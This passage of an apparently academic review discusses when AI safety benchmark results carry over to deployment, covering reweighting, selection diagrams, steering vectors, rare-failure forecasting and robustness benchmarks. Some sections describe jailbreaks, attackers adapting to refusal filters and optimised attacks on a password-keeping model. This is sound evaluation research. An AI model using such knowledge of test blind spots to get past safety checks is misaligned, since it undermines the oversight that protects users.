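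If only the requests differ between test and deployment, the selection node $S$ points at $Z$. Every path from $S$ to the outcome then passes through $Z$, so reweighting by kind of request is correct and doesn't require measuring the model's internal state. If only the systems differ, the same reasoning applies to $W$, provided there is overlap, meaning the benchmark included every kind of system found in deployment.

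Now suppose that the developer compresses the model after testing. The same request may produce a different internal state, so the selection node points at $H$. Reweighting the requests leaves the path from $S$ through $H$ to the outcome open. Conditioning on $H$ closes that path but opens others, because $H$ is a common effect of $S$, the request and the system. The developer has to condition on all three variables:

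$$P^*(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_{z,w,h} P(y \mid do(m), h, z, w)\,P^*(h \mid do(m), z, w)\,P^*(z, w)$$

The middle term describes how the compressed model, with the method applied, responds internally to each kind of request in each system. To estimate it, someone has to run that model and measure a state that is hard even to define. If nobody records $H$, the selection node in effect points at the outcome, and the developer has to test the compressed model directly. This diagram fits the unlearning comparison by Fan and colleagues, in which compression reversed the ranking of NPO and RMU. A developer could not have predicted the reversal by reweighting the test questions, because the questions had not changed.

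Both versions of the diagram treat the request as given, which is reasonable for single questions but not for conversations. Mukundan and colleagues point out that what a user types next may depend on the model's replies, the interface and the user's workflow. A refusal may lead someone to rephrase or leave, and an attacker may study the refusals. The method then affects which requests come later, so the developer has to weight those requests by how often they occur with the method running, as with the first replies above.

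Filling in such a formula usually takes several studies. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) calls this meta-synthesis, which splits the effect of interest into pieces and takes each piece from a study whose diagram allows that piece to be transported. Pearl contrasts this with ordinary meta-analysis, which he describes as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas" because it takes weighted averages of whole studies.

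Studies combined in one argument also have to fit together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two sound studies may not form a chain, because the second may concern a different system, population, outcome, set of conditions or period. One study might test a bare model on legal questions, and another might have lawyers review memos from a product that searches case law. Both concern legal work, but the first result is not a premise for the second. Vendors advertised that the design of their legal research tools kept them free of hallucinations (invented content), but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries. Reynolds would apply Pearl and Bareinboim's conditions to any causal link in such an argument, but they cover only that link, and someone still has to check that each link connects to the next.

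### The extrapolator's circle

All of this requires knowing which mechanisms differ, which may be difficult to find out. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. People extrapolate when they cannot study the target directly. But to show that the source is a good guide, they seem to need detailed causal knowledge of the target, and if they had that knowledge, they would not need the source.

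Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, applies the objection to reweighting. Two populations can differ in how common some condition is, in how that condition changes the effect, or in whether the treatment causes the outcome at all. Reweighting corrects only for how common the condition is. Extra tuition, for example, might make schooling more effective in one population but less effective in another, where classmates stigmatise the pupils who need it. In a simple linear model, the effect of schooling is $b + gw$, where $w$ is the amount of extra tuition, and reweighting works only if $g$ is the same in both populations. The source experiment gives $g$ for the source. The most direct way to learn $g$ for the target is to vary both schooling and tuition there, but that experiment would reveal the effect without the source data. An error about $g$ can be serious because a change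 in its sign can turn a helpful treatment into a harmful one.

Interventions also need other conditions in order to work, which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls supporting factors. In Khosrowi's example, insecticide-treated bed nets prevent malaria only if people hang them properly, and in some places people use them for fishing. Refusal training may similarly need the model to see a whole request at once, which it cannot do inside a scaffold that splits requests into parts.

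Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the process where a difference is likely and would matter. Aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. Since nobody could run the experiment on people, researchers compared how the three species metabolise the poison. Mice detoxify it very effectively at a late stage and rats and humans do not, so the rat was the better guide to humans. The most useful stage to compare is a late one that any effect has to pass through. If exposure changes that stage in both species, earlier differences do not affect whether the poison causes cancer, though they may affect how often.

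Khosrowi doubts that this helps much with new policies. People had already been exposed to aflatoxins, so there were data on exposure and cancer in humans. But where nobody has handed out bed nets, there are no records of how people use them. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately in such cases, for instance by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net.

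AI developers have an easier task than aid agencies because they can run the system they plan to deploy before any user sees it. They can also establish that some mechanisms are the same in testing and deployment. If the product uses the same weights and text-generation settings as the benchmark did, the model's reply to any complete input has the same distribution in both, so the reply needs no selection node.

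Selection diagrams also require less knowledge than the circularity implies, since the developer has to know whether a mechanism is shared but not what it is. Partial knowledge is enough to settle some cases. For example, if a product runs its filter mostly on hostile conversations, the developer can ignore a selection node that points only at the choice of method, because the experiment sets the method itself. A developer who knows that compression has altered the model, but has no record of its internal states, can rule out relying on the old benchmark.

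Many cases fall between these, and the objection is strong there. Pearl and Bareinboim argue that the analysis is still useful when the developer only partly knows where the settings differ, because it shows which missing facts the conclusion depends on.

### Models at different levels of detail

The argument from identical weights holds only when the full inputs match word for word. Benchmarks and logs usually record something coarser, such as topic, and inputs on the same topic may be worded differently in testing and deployment. So a mechanism that is the same for exact text can differ for topics, as it did in the example about intent.

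Causal abstraction is the theory of how detailed causal models relate to coarser ones. In a faithful abstraction, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) measures an abstraction's error by the distance between those two answers. For example, the label "disguised request" would have a large error if only some disguises worked on the AI model, because the effect of a disguise would then depend on details that the label omits.

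*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to transport by looking for a single map that converts the source's results into the target's for every intervention at once. If an exact map exists, every effect carries over. Such a map may not exist even when several individual effects are transportable, each by its own formula.

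If there is no exact map, the method uses the best approximate one and turns its error into an interval for the target effect. A developer can use this interval when no transport formula exists, or when nobody has collected data from the target yet. In the paper's tests on simulated data and one real ecological dataset, the intervals always contained the true effect.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about how far the target's mechanisms may have moved from the source's. The general interval was sometimes too wide to be informative. A version that also used a prior guess about the direction of the change was several times narrower, but it relies on that guess being right. Felekis and colleagues derive their bounds for linear models, and language models are far from linear. Their source and target also have the same variables at the same level of detail, so the method does not yet cover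 cases where the benchmark records only topics but the exact wording matters in deployment.

### Steering vectors and other interpretability claims

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and some of their findings can serve as safety methods. A steering vector, for example, is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, perhaps to make it refuse more often. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call on the field to state such findings as causal claims and to ask when they transport, meaning when they still hold in a new setting. They ask whether a vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on one set of prompts will also work on other prompts, in other models or in deployment. They say interpretability researchers have largely not adopted the tools for answering such questions.

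An experiment shows that adding a refusal vector to a model changes how often it refuses under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues point out that this does not establish that the vector is the model's refusal mechanism, or that it will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and they regard such failures as predictable results of unexamined transportability assumptions. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They have not yet tested whether causal analysis can predict these failures in advance.

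The refusal diagram suggests how such a prediction might work. If the model stays the same and only the prompts change, the selection node points at the request, and a researcher who knows the vector's effect on each kind of prompt can reweight those effects to match the mix of prompts in deployment. If someone applies the vector to a different model, selection nodes point at the internal state and probably at the reply, and the original experiment is little help in predicting the vector's effect.

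*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that large models have many directions in their activations that do not affect the output, so adding one of these to a steering vector changes the vector but not its effect on behaviour. In experiments on five traits and two model families, the altered and original vectors had indistinguishable effects across varied prompts. This may be harmless while the model stays fixed, but a direction that has no effect with one set of weights may have one after retraining or compression. A developer who has tested the vectors only on the original model cannot know which of them will still work.

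## Recalculating the result for a different mix of inputs

If test and deployment differ only in how common each kind of request is, the deployed failure rate is $\sum_z P(y \mid do(m), z)\,P^*(z)$, the reweighting formula from the previous section. Reweighting can change which method looks better.

### When a new mix reverses the ranking

In an invented example, methods A and B are tested on two kinds of harmful request, plain and disguised. Method A stops nearly all plain requests but is weak against disguised ones, while B performs more evenly across the two.

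| Failure rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1% | 6% |
| Disguised requests | 30% | 12% |
| Benchmark mix, 10% disguised | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| Deployment mix, 40% disguised | 12.6% | 8.4% |

A's failure rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 percent on the benchmark and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 30 = 12.6 percent in deployment. A's rate more than triples while B's rises by about a quarter, so B becomes the better choice.

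Let $q$ be the share of disguised requests. A fails on $1 + 29q$ percent of requests and B on $6 + 6q$ percent. The two failure rates are equal when $23q = 5$, so $q = 5/23$, or about 21.7 percent. To choose between the methods, a developer only needs to know whether disguised requests make up more or less than that share of the product's traffic.

The difference between two methods' failure rates on any mix of requests is the average of their differences on each kind of request, weighted by each kind's share of the mix. Here, A's failure rate is 5 points lower than B's on plain requests and 18 points higher on disguised ones. Changing the mix can reverse a ranking only if each method does better on some kind of request, because a method that does better on every kind does better on every mix. In that case, some mix will reverse the ranking, though the product may never receive that mix.

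This rule requires both methods to face the same mix, which may not be true if attackers learn that A is weak against disguises and send it more disguised requests. The rule can also fail if the labels are too coarse. If B is better on translated requests and worse on role-play, the 18-point gap for disguised requests is an average that depends on the mix of the two, so it could change in deployment.

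The averages alone, 3.9 and 6.6 percent, are not enough for any of these calculations. A third method that fails on 3.4 percent of plain requests and 8.4 percent of disguised ones also averages 3.9 percent on the benchmark, but it fails less often than B on both kinds and therefore in every mix. A benchmark should therefore report the average, the result for each kind of input, and the number of items of each kind.

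### What reweighting costs

Suppose the benchmark had 1,000 prompts, 900 plain and 100 disguised. To represent a 60/40 mix, each plain prompt has to count as two-thirds of a prompt and each disguised one as four. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{900 \times \tfrac{4}{9} + 100 \times 16} = 500$$

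Reweighting therefore cuts the effective sample size in half by this formula, which assumes that outcomes vary equally for both kinds of prompt. A's outcomes vary much more on disguised prompts, which are the scarce ones, so for A the reweighted test is only as precise as about 320 random draws from the deployment mix.

Because of that loss, the reweighted result doesn't show which method is better. In the benchmark mix, A leads by 2.7 points with a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.9, if the two methods' errors are independent. After reweighting, B leads by 4.2 points, but the margin of error is 4.5. With only 100 disguised prompts, the 18-point gap could plausibly be anything from 7 to 29 points, so the crossing point could be anywhere from 15 to 42 percent disguised prompts.

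Testing 500 prompts of each kind would avoid most of this uncertainty. The margin of error in the deployment mix would fall from 4.5 points to 2.4, while the margin in the original mix would rise only from 1.9 to 2.1. Benchmark authors who don't know the target mix should include many prompts of every kind. A developer with access to logs can also build the test from production conversations.

### Kinds of input that nobody tested

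The estimate quickly becomes less precise as a kind of input becomes scarcer in the test. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts had been disguised, the effective sample size would have been 61. If none had been, overlap would have failed, and the formula would have had no failure rate to use for disguised prompts. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) point out in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* that, without further assumptions, the source data are consistent with any average outcome outside the conditions they cover.

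If a kind of input is missing from the test, a developer can easily hide the problem by accident. A developer who drops that kind and rescales the other weights is assuming that the method fails on it as often as it does, on average, on the rest.

Without that assumption, the developer can still work out how much the missing kind of request could matter. Suppose 5 percent of the deployed requests are images, which the benchmark never included, and the rest have the 60/40 mix. B's 4.2-point lead on the rest contributes 4.0 points overall. The images could shift the comparison by up to 5 points either way, if one method failed on all of them and the other on none. So B could be ahead by 9 points or behind by 1. If images made up less than about 4 percent of requests, B would stay ahead regardless of the results on them. Above that share, the developer would need to test the images or give a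 reason why A would not do much better on them.

Overlap can also fail for the surrounding system, and testing more prompts doesn't fix that. Boyarsky and colleagues study experiments with small loans in several countries. To predict the effect in Bosnia, they have data from six other countries but nine terms describing the lending environment, such as interest rates and loan sizes. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons. Surveying more households in each country makes these comparisons more precise but doesn't increase their number.

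Suppose researchers tested a safety method on a bare model answering single questions, and again on an agent with tools in long conversations. Even if tools and conversation length each changed the method's effect by a fixed amount, and these amounts added up, researchers could calculate only their sum by comparing the two results. They could not calculate how well the method would work in a product with tools and short conversations.

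### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A benchmark may cover every kind of request and still record no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 95 percent confidence, no failures in 1,000 trials is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million requests.

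This limit applies only to the mix that the researchers tested. Suppose the 1,000 clean trials were 900 plain requests and 100 disguised ones. All the failures could be on disguised requests, where 100 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. If 40 percent of deployed requests are disguised, the limit for deployment is about 1.2 percent, or 12,000 failures per million requests, which is four times the limit for the tested mix.

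Clean results are also poor evidence for ranking methods. A model that fails once in 2,000 prompts has a 77 percent chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure, while a model that fails twice as often has a 59 percent chance. Kaur calculates that when failures are rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds that a model has half that failure rate. A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones helps more than a longer test. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a complete attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign would then be as strong evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts would be that its failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

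The chance of seeing a rare failure also depends on how many times people try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five open models. With a single answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them and Qwen to 63.9 percent. Llama looked safer than Qwen at small numbers of samples but less safe after about 1,000, a reversal caused only by the number of attempts. A benchmark that takes one answer per request therefore gives little information about the safety of a product where an attacker can keep regenerating answers.

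Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is impractical, so researchers have looked for estimates that need fewer. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution where failures are more common and then weights each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This is the same idea as reweighting a benchmark, applied to answers instead of requests. Their method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and keep shifting computation towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and proposes scoring rules for judging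 such estimates.

### Forecasting the worst query

Estimating the risk of one query doesn't tell us the risk of queries that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one by measuring each query's elicitation probability, $p$, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if every answer in the test was harmless.

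They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the top end:

$$\log P(\psi > t) \approx a t + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten points and extend the line. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is $-(\log n + b)/a$. They convert this score back into a probability. For example, they can use a test of 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 will be.

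Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on attempts to get Claude models to give information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their combinations of test and deployment size, the figure was 72 percent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

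The forecasts were less useful for comparisons. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used them to predict which of two models would find the more effective attack query on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more frequent winner. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. A developer could use such a forecast to reject a much worse method, but it would be little help in choosing between two similar ones.

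Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues have since used answers scored by a judge model to forecast average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. They also found that innocent rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, which is a reason to include many wordings in the test.

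The forecasts depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution, so they can handle a change in scale but not in mix. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that they can be wrong even when the mix stays the same. It used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

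One cause of forecast error that Schwarzer and Niekum identify is a kind of input so rare that the test misses it. In a controlled experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set missed them, the straight line described only the milder attacks. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. The two sets of prompts did not overlap, and the ten highest scores could not have revealed this.

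They suggest changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it until its worst scores fall close to the line. This cut the squared error about sixtyfold in the password experiment and also lowered the worst-case risk. But the training needs a large set of prompts that includes the rare kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

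### How much of the difference reweighting explains

Everything so far has relied on each method's failure rate for a given kind of request staying the same in deployment. Let $\tau(z)$ be the method contrast for inputs of kind $z$. The total change in the contrast between test and deployment has two parts:

$$\tau^* - \tau = \sum_z \tau(z)\,[P^*(z) - P(z)] + \sum_z [\tau^*(z) - \tau(z)]\,P^*(z)$$

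The first sum is the change due to the mix, which reweighting corrects. For methods A and B, this change is 6.9 points, which takes the result from A leading by 2.7 to B leading by 4.2. The second sum is the change within each kind of input, which we assume is zero when we reweight. Social scientists have enough repeated experiments to check that assumption.

The results of this kind of recalculation are discouraging. In *Is it who you are or where you are?* (2021), Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues studied welfare-to-work programmes that had run randomised trials at several sites. They reweighted each site to the same mix of participants, so any remaining variation in the effect had to come from something else. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler report in *Beyond reweighting* (2025) that differences in the mix of participants explained less than 10 percent of the discrepancies between those sites.

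Jin and colleagues ran a broader check on two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. The projects included 680 studies, covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the second site's result from the first site's full results and the second site's participant characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and politics. They then compared the prediction with the real result. After reweighting, the 95 percent intervals contained the real result less than 95 percent of the time. Sometimes they did worse than intervals with no adjustment, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. These laboratories were trying to copy one another, so a benchmark and a product will usually differ more than two of these sites did.

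But the recorded characteristics were still useful as a warning, because sites that differed more in them also tended to differ more in how similar people responded. When Jin and colleagues put both differences on a common scale, the recorded difference was usually larger. They therefore widened the interval around the reweighted estimate in proportion to the recorded difference. The widened intervals reached 95 percent coverage in most cases and were much narrower than intervals based on worst-case assumptions.

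Their explanation is that many small accidents, such as who happened to sign up, disturb recorded and unrecorded characteristics about equally. This may describe gradual drift among a product's ordinary users, but not an attacker who searches for a wording that defeats a filter. The explanation also fails if someone deliberately matches the two settings. A benchmark built to have the same topics as the product would show no recorded difference, however much the wording within each topic differed, and the interval would be far too narrow.

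When the mix changes a lot, the widened interval can be too wide to use. Raising the share of disguised requests from 10 to 40 percent shifts the benchmark's only recorded variable by one standard deviation. Under the same independence assumption as before, the rule would give an interval of about 30 points on either side of B's 4.2-point lead.

Reweighting may well work better for AI models than for people. A benchmark author can choose labels that are known to affect whether a method fails, while age and income may have little to do with how someone responds to a psychology experiment. The developer can also check the second sum directly by running both methods offline on a few hundred disguised requests from the logs and seeing whether the failure rates are still close to 30 and 12 percent.

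## Robustness methods under new data and adaptive attackers

Reweighting corrects benchmark results for a new mix of familiar inputs, but robustness defences should also work on inputs unlike those in the test. New data usually lower every method's accuracy but often don't change how the methods rank. Attackers are more likely to change the ranking, because they adapt their inputs to the method the developer chose.

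### New images, same order

Image recognition has the longest record of such tests. Researchers spent much of the 2010s competing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and some suspected that the winning models had merely adapted to its test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original instructions for checking the labels.

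Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the 10,000 new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152 was 21st on both test sets and AlexNet was 64th on both. A model's new accuracy was close to a straight-line function of its old one:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

By this formula, a 10-point lead on the old images becomes an 11-point lead on the new ones. The models that changed rank were nearly tied. The first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2 percent on the new images, with a margin of error of about one point.

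Later models' lead over earlier models grew slightly on the new images. It should have shrunk if the later models had adapted to the old test images, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were just a little harder. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. This fits the rule that a method that does better on every kind of input does better on every mix. If the stronger models were better on both easy and hard images, a larger share of hard images would lower every score without changing the models' ranking.

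Accuracy therefore depended heavily on how people picked the images. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, give a causal explanation for a similar drop on LAIONet, a dataset whose images they selected by caption alone. ImageNet's annotators looked at each picture before deciding whether to keep it, which favoured stereotypical views of each object. In a selection diagram, the selection node would point at the images. The model's response to a given image is the same in both settings.

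*ImageNot* was a much tougher test of whether models keep their ranking on new data. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different from it as they could manage. They chose 1,000 unrelated categories that do not appear in ImageNet and collected web images by matching captions to category definitions, with no human checking. The datasets look so different that a classifier could tell which one an image came from 97 percent of the time.

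Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new dataset. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in the same order. The relative gains also matched, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. They gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance to avoid steering the results towards the order they already knew.

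This is good evidence about model designs but not about trained models, because every design was trained on the new data. A company that deploys an existing model is in the situation that Recht and colleagues tested. Salaudeen and Hardt also chose designs that were milestones in the field, many far apart in accuracy. When they trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. They also cite earlier work in which rankings did not replicate cleanly on small, older datasets.

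### Invariance methods and Colored MNIST

Many robustness methods target spurious correlations, which are associations that help a model in training but do not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has mostly seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and so labels any animal on grass a cow. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training data, so it uses any association that reduces that error. Invariance methods train on data from several environments and try to use only the associations that are the same in all of them.

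*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a method of this type, IRM, and tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time. Colour matches the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, so in training it predicts the label better than shape does. In the test environment, colour matches the label in only 10 percent of images.

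ERM scored 87.4 percent in the training environments and 17.1 percent in the test environment, because it had learned to rely on colour. IRM scored 70.8 percent in training and 66.9 percent in the test environment. IRM is designed to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. Shape meets this condition because it is equally reliable in both training environments, but colour does not, because a red digit is stronger evidence of the label in one than in the other.

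As with methods A and B, the better choice between IRM and ERM depends on the mix in the target data. If training scores are close to the scores on fresh images from the same environments, IRM does better when colour matches the label less than about 66 percent of the time, and ERM does better above that share. This threshold is where straight lines drawn through the reported scores cross.

IRM's large advantage on Colored MNIST mostly disappeared in broader comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, ran one of these comparisons. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced DomainBed, a framework for testing methods like IRM under equal conditions, and they trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets. *WILDS* (2020) compared ERM with IRM and two other methods on data that had changed for ordinary reasons,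 such as new hospitals and new wildlife cameras.

| Test (higher is better) | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original experiment | 17.1 | 66.9 |
| Colored MNIST in DomainBed, tuned on the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Colored MNIST in DomainBed, tuned by holding out one training environment at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Colored MNIST in DomainBed, tuned on the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 |
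| Average of all seven DomainBed datasets, tuned on the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| WILDS, animals in photographs from new cameras | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| WILDS, toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group | 56.0 | 66.3 |

The original score comes from a single test environment, while DomainBed averages over several, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

### How tuning changes the ranking

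The DomainBed rows for Colored MNIST differ only in model selection, which means choosing a method's settings and picking one of the resulting models. IRM's settings include how heavily to penalise unstable features. Researchers usually pick the model that does best on held-out images from the training environments. Colour predicts the label well in those environments, and in the original experiment IRM was 16.6 points less accurate there than ERM. Tuning IRM this way would therefore tend to favour settings that let it use colour.

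IRM had a clear lead only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method on data from the test environment. They call this oracle selection and do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, because it uses data that the method is not supposed to have. They advise anyone who proposes a method to also specify how to tune it. The tuning procedure should therefore be evaluated as part of any robustness method. A developer with labelled data from the deployment might get the result in the oracle row, while one without such data should expect a result closer to those in the other rows.

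Even with oracle selection, IRM's small lead over ERM across all seven datasets (an average of 69.2 against 68.9) came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six, ERM averaged 70.7 and IRM 69.0.

Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for the WILDS results, because researchers tuned each method on a separate set of shifted data, such as photographs from cameras that were in neither the training set nor the test set. IRM still scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets where they ran both, though some of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The exception was the set of toxic comments, where the score is accuracy on the demographic group that the model handles worst. *WILDS* attributes IRM's gain there to an implementation detail that showed the model more examples from the minority group. Group DRO, which directly minimises error on the worst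 group, scored higher still, at 70.0 percent.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the environment affects how images relate to labels in Colored MNIST, but probably affects only what the images look like in their other datasets. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog look different, but both are labeled "dog". On those datasets, a method that discards features whose relation to the label has changed has little to discard, and may lose useful information.

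*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Methods that remove spurious correlations do well when the misleading signal is simple and changes a lot between environments, as colour does. They have less information to use when the shift is subtle and spread over many features, as in most of DomainBed. The amount of training data also seems to matter. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, IRM led ERM by 3 points with 500 training images (72.0 against 69.0 percent) and by 1 point with 2,000. With 500 images, the results varied by about 2 points between runs, so the 3-point lead is uncertain.

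It is tempting to conclude that a model should use only the causes of the outcome, since those relationships are the most likely to stay the same. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, show with a constructed example that this can be a poor choice. They compare three classifiers in two source settings and one target:

| Error rate | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
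|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the causes plus an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Uses only the causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Uses only a stable consequence of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Of the three classifiers, the one that performs best in both sources performs worst in the target. The second uses only causes of the outcome and is perfectly stable, but it makes five times as many errors in the target as the third, which uses a consequence of the outcome. That consequence remains a reliable predictor because the mechanism that produces it is the same in all three settings. A developer can't tell from the source error rates which classifier will do well in the target, since the first and third both do well in the sources. Telling them apart requires a selection diagram or some other knowledge of which mechanisms may change.

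### Accuracy on the line

After Recht and colleagues' study, researchers found the same straight-line pattern in many other datasets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) showed that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. This held across model designs, settings and training times, in tasks from satellite images to wildlife photographs. If this pattern always held, a developer could choose the model with the best benchmark score without worrying that the ranking would reverse on shifted data. But Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations in some cases, including a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

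Later work found conditions in which models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when wrong labels in the training data are combined with many irrelevant features. They proved a lower bound on the error under shift for a simple linear classifier.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern is partly a product of the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift would reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the strong positive correlation disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks they audited still have the correlation. So when ERM beats a robustness method on one of these benchmarks, it may be because the spurious features did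 not change in a harmful way. They suggest building future benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that can suddenly break old associations.

On this view, results on DomainBed and WILDS are good evidence about the shifts in those benchmarks but weak evidence about deployments where a spurious association reverses. The argument does not justify choosing IRM, since it gives no reason to expect such a reversal in any particular product.

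A benchmark's average can also hide groups of examples on which the usual pattern reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in the shifted part of several datasets. For a chosen group size, their algorithm chooses examples to make the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the group as low as possible. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and checked each group on models not used in the search.

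In one task, models were trained to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from several hospital systems and then tested on 71,433 X-rays from another. Across all of those images, the correlation between accuracy at the original hospitals and accuracy at the new one was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images, it was −0.60. Models that did better at the original hospitals tended to do *worse* on more than three-quarters of the new images, but results on the rest hid this. Subsets with reversed correlations also made up about half of a dataset of toxic comments, but only 6 percent of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

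Two checks reduce the concern that an algorithm free to pick any examples will find strange groups. Random groups of the same size had strong positive correlations, and groups of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so the reversed groups are not simply the hardest cases. Some of the reversed groups also make medical sense. The X-ray group, for instance, had a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

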